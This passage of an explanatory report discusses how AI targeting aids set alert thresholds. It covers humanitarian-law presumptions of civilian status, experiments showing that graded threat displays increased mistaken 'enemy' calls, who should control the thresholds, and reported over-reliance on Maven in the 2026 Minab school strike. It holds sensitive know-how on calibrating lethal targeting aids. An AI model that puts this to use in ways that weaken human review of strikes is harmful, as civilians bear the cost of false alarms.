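None of these rules translates into a likelihood ratio. The protocol does not specify how much doubt triggers the presumption, and states disagree about it. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption applies only where substantial doubt remains and does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. This declaration gives force protection some weight, but it does not let a commander treat the absence of a friendly signal as proof that a target is an enemy.

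The duties concern the decision to attack, so they do not rule out a loosely set search cue. A cue that makes a soldier look more carefully may even help with verification. But a loose setting can produce so many alerts that reviewers have only seconds for each, and a commander who chose that setting would find it hard to argue that nothing more was feasible. The presumption helps only when someone has a doubt, and a reviewer may have none if the display shows a building as a confirmed military site and hides how old or weak the evidence is.

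### Graded threat displays

One way to preserve doubt is to show how strong the evidence is instead of just giving an alert. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested this in 1988 with "likelihood alarm displays". Participants did a tracking task while monitoring four numbers for a signal, and the aid showed how likely a signal was. They found that graded alerts could help people divide their attention between the tasks without necessarily adding to their load. But Wickens and Colcombe tested a "maybe" level for possible aircraft conflicts and found no benefit.

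The evidence from soldiers is not encouraging so far. In the 2024 virtual-reality experiment, Gardony and colleagues analysed data from 29 of the 36 soldiers and found little evidence that either the threat bars or the rows of dots changed the overall error rate. They had expected both displays to make decisions more accurate.

The bar and the dots may have made soldiers more likely to make a dangerous error, calling someone an enemy who was not. When a figure wore a clear camouflage pattern but started far away, an estimated 18% of "enemy" answers were wrong with a plain box, 39% with the bar and 33% with the dots. When the figure started nearer, no more than about 10% were wrong with any display. Gardony and colleagues concluded that soldiers trusted the threat estimate more when they could not see well, and gave up their usual caution about calling someone an enemy.

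These estimates are imprecise. The plausible range was 6% to 34% for the plain box and 20% to 47% for the dots, and the researchers did not report a direct test of the difference between displays. The task also encouraged soldiers to answer quickly. They took 3.3 seconds on average, but the threat estimate became more accurate only as the figure approached, so they may have acted on its least reliable readings.

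A graded display still needs a threshold. Each soldier has to decide which grade justifies firing, unless commanders attach an action to each grade. Ralston's system had five grades, and in general only "hostile" led directly to an engagement. The last column of the table combines his invented error rates with his assumption that 90% of the aircraft were friendly.

| Label | Friends given this label | Enemies given this label | Share of aircraft with this label that are friendly |
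|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 0.06% | 13% | 4% |
| Unknown, assume enemy | 4.4% | 65% | 38% |
| Unknown, evaluated | 2.4% | 6.5% | 77% |
| Unknown, assume friend | 4.9% | 7.3% | 86% |
| Friend | 88% | 8.7% | 99% |

More than a third of the aircraft in the second grade are friendly, but a crew under attack would be tempted to fire on aircraft in that grade because most enemies fall into it. The extra grade is useful if it leads someone to seek more evidence, but crews may come to read it as "hostile", which would be dangerous.

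### Who may change the setting

Setting a threshold requires several kinds of knowledge that no one person is likely to have. Engineers can measure how the aid's hits and false alarms change with its threshold. Intelligence staff can estimate how many of the people or vehicles in an area are hostile. Only commanders, with legal advice, have the authority to weigh the harm from misses against the harm from false alarms. How users respond to the aid can be learned only by testing it with them. Ralston thought reliable sensor data would be the hardest part to obtain.

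He also saw an advantage in making the calculation explicit, because existing rules for identifying aircraft often rested on unstated assumptions about the harm from errors and the mix of friends and enemies. Commanders could quickly adapt an explicit rule to local conditions. Nobody had adapted the Patriot batteries' missile criteria to Iraq in this way.

A threshold can also become wrong when conditions change, even if nobody adjusts it. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times cites, the military's Maven software identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, the software identified fewer than 30% correctly. These figures are too old to describe the current software, but they show how much conditions can affect accuracy. Fog does not change the likelihood ratio that justifies an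 alert, but it changes the score that corresponds to that ratio, so engineers would have to recalibrate the aid.

Soldiers have a claim to some control over the threshold, because they know their own workload and can see when an aid keeps marking warm rocks. Monfort and colleagues worried that soldiers would lower it too far. A soldier in danger also has good reason to give more weight to the threat than to the people a wrong label might harm. Soldiers could reasonably be allowed to adjust search cues within tested limits, while only a commander could change the threshold for "hostile" labels and strike recommendations, and would have to record the change. Everyone who sees the aid's output also needs to know about any change, because an alert is weaker evidence when the threshold is lower.

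### Human approval and US policy in 2026

The 2023 version of Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every shot, and it does not set an acceptable false-alarm rate. Because the directive covers weapon systems, it largely excludes software that only recommends targets. The main safeguard officials cite for such software is that a human commander makes the decision.

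At a congressional hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026) lists five witnesses, including researchers from Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and the University of Massachusetts Boston.

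The worked example supports that warning. If reviewers approved every alert from the strict aid, a person would have authorised each decision, but all 49 false alarms would get through. Approval protects people only insofar as reviewers reject false alerts more often than true ones. In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) set out in *Questions for Congress* what legislators should ask defence officials about AI targeting and its safeguards for civilians. The most informative answers officials could give would include the share of known false alerts that reviewers rejected and how long they had to review each one.

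Much of the concern in Congress comes from a strike on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports that a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, less than 100 yards from an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval installation. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the attack to the United States and counted 157 dead, including 123 children, though other counts are higher.

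In late October, the Pentagon had still not published its investigation of the strike, and AI's part in it remained officially unresolved. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that people involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that the Maven Smart System included the school among its recommended targets, and that some US Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site. Bloomberg did not report that software ordered or carried out the attack.

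In March, officials had told The New York Times (2026) that people, rather than new technology, had probably caused the error. Both accounts can be true if people failed to update the record and Maven then passed the mistake on. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019, but that the note went unseen because the military's systems were not connected. None of this shows that the school would have been spared without Maven.

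If these accounts are right, a stricter threshold might not have helped. Maven is a system for planning strikes, and the reported error was an outdated record rather than weak evidence in an image. A reviewer who consulted the same record would have found it consistent with the recommendation. Sorkin and Woods allowed for this kind of overlap between the information available to the machine and to the person. The more the two overlap, the less useful a second opinion is. Recent satellite images, which showed the school's separate entrance, would have been a better check.

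According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, Central Command now reviews planned targets more thoroughly before authorising strikes and uses more public information about civilian activity. The command, the Pentagon's Maven office and the contractor Palantir also made dozens of changes to the software, which can now flag inconsistencies in the intelligence and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. Maven still can't correct the military's authoritative databases. How well the new warnings work will depend partly on the threshold that triggers them, and on whether analysts keep checking them after many turn out to be false.
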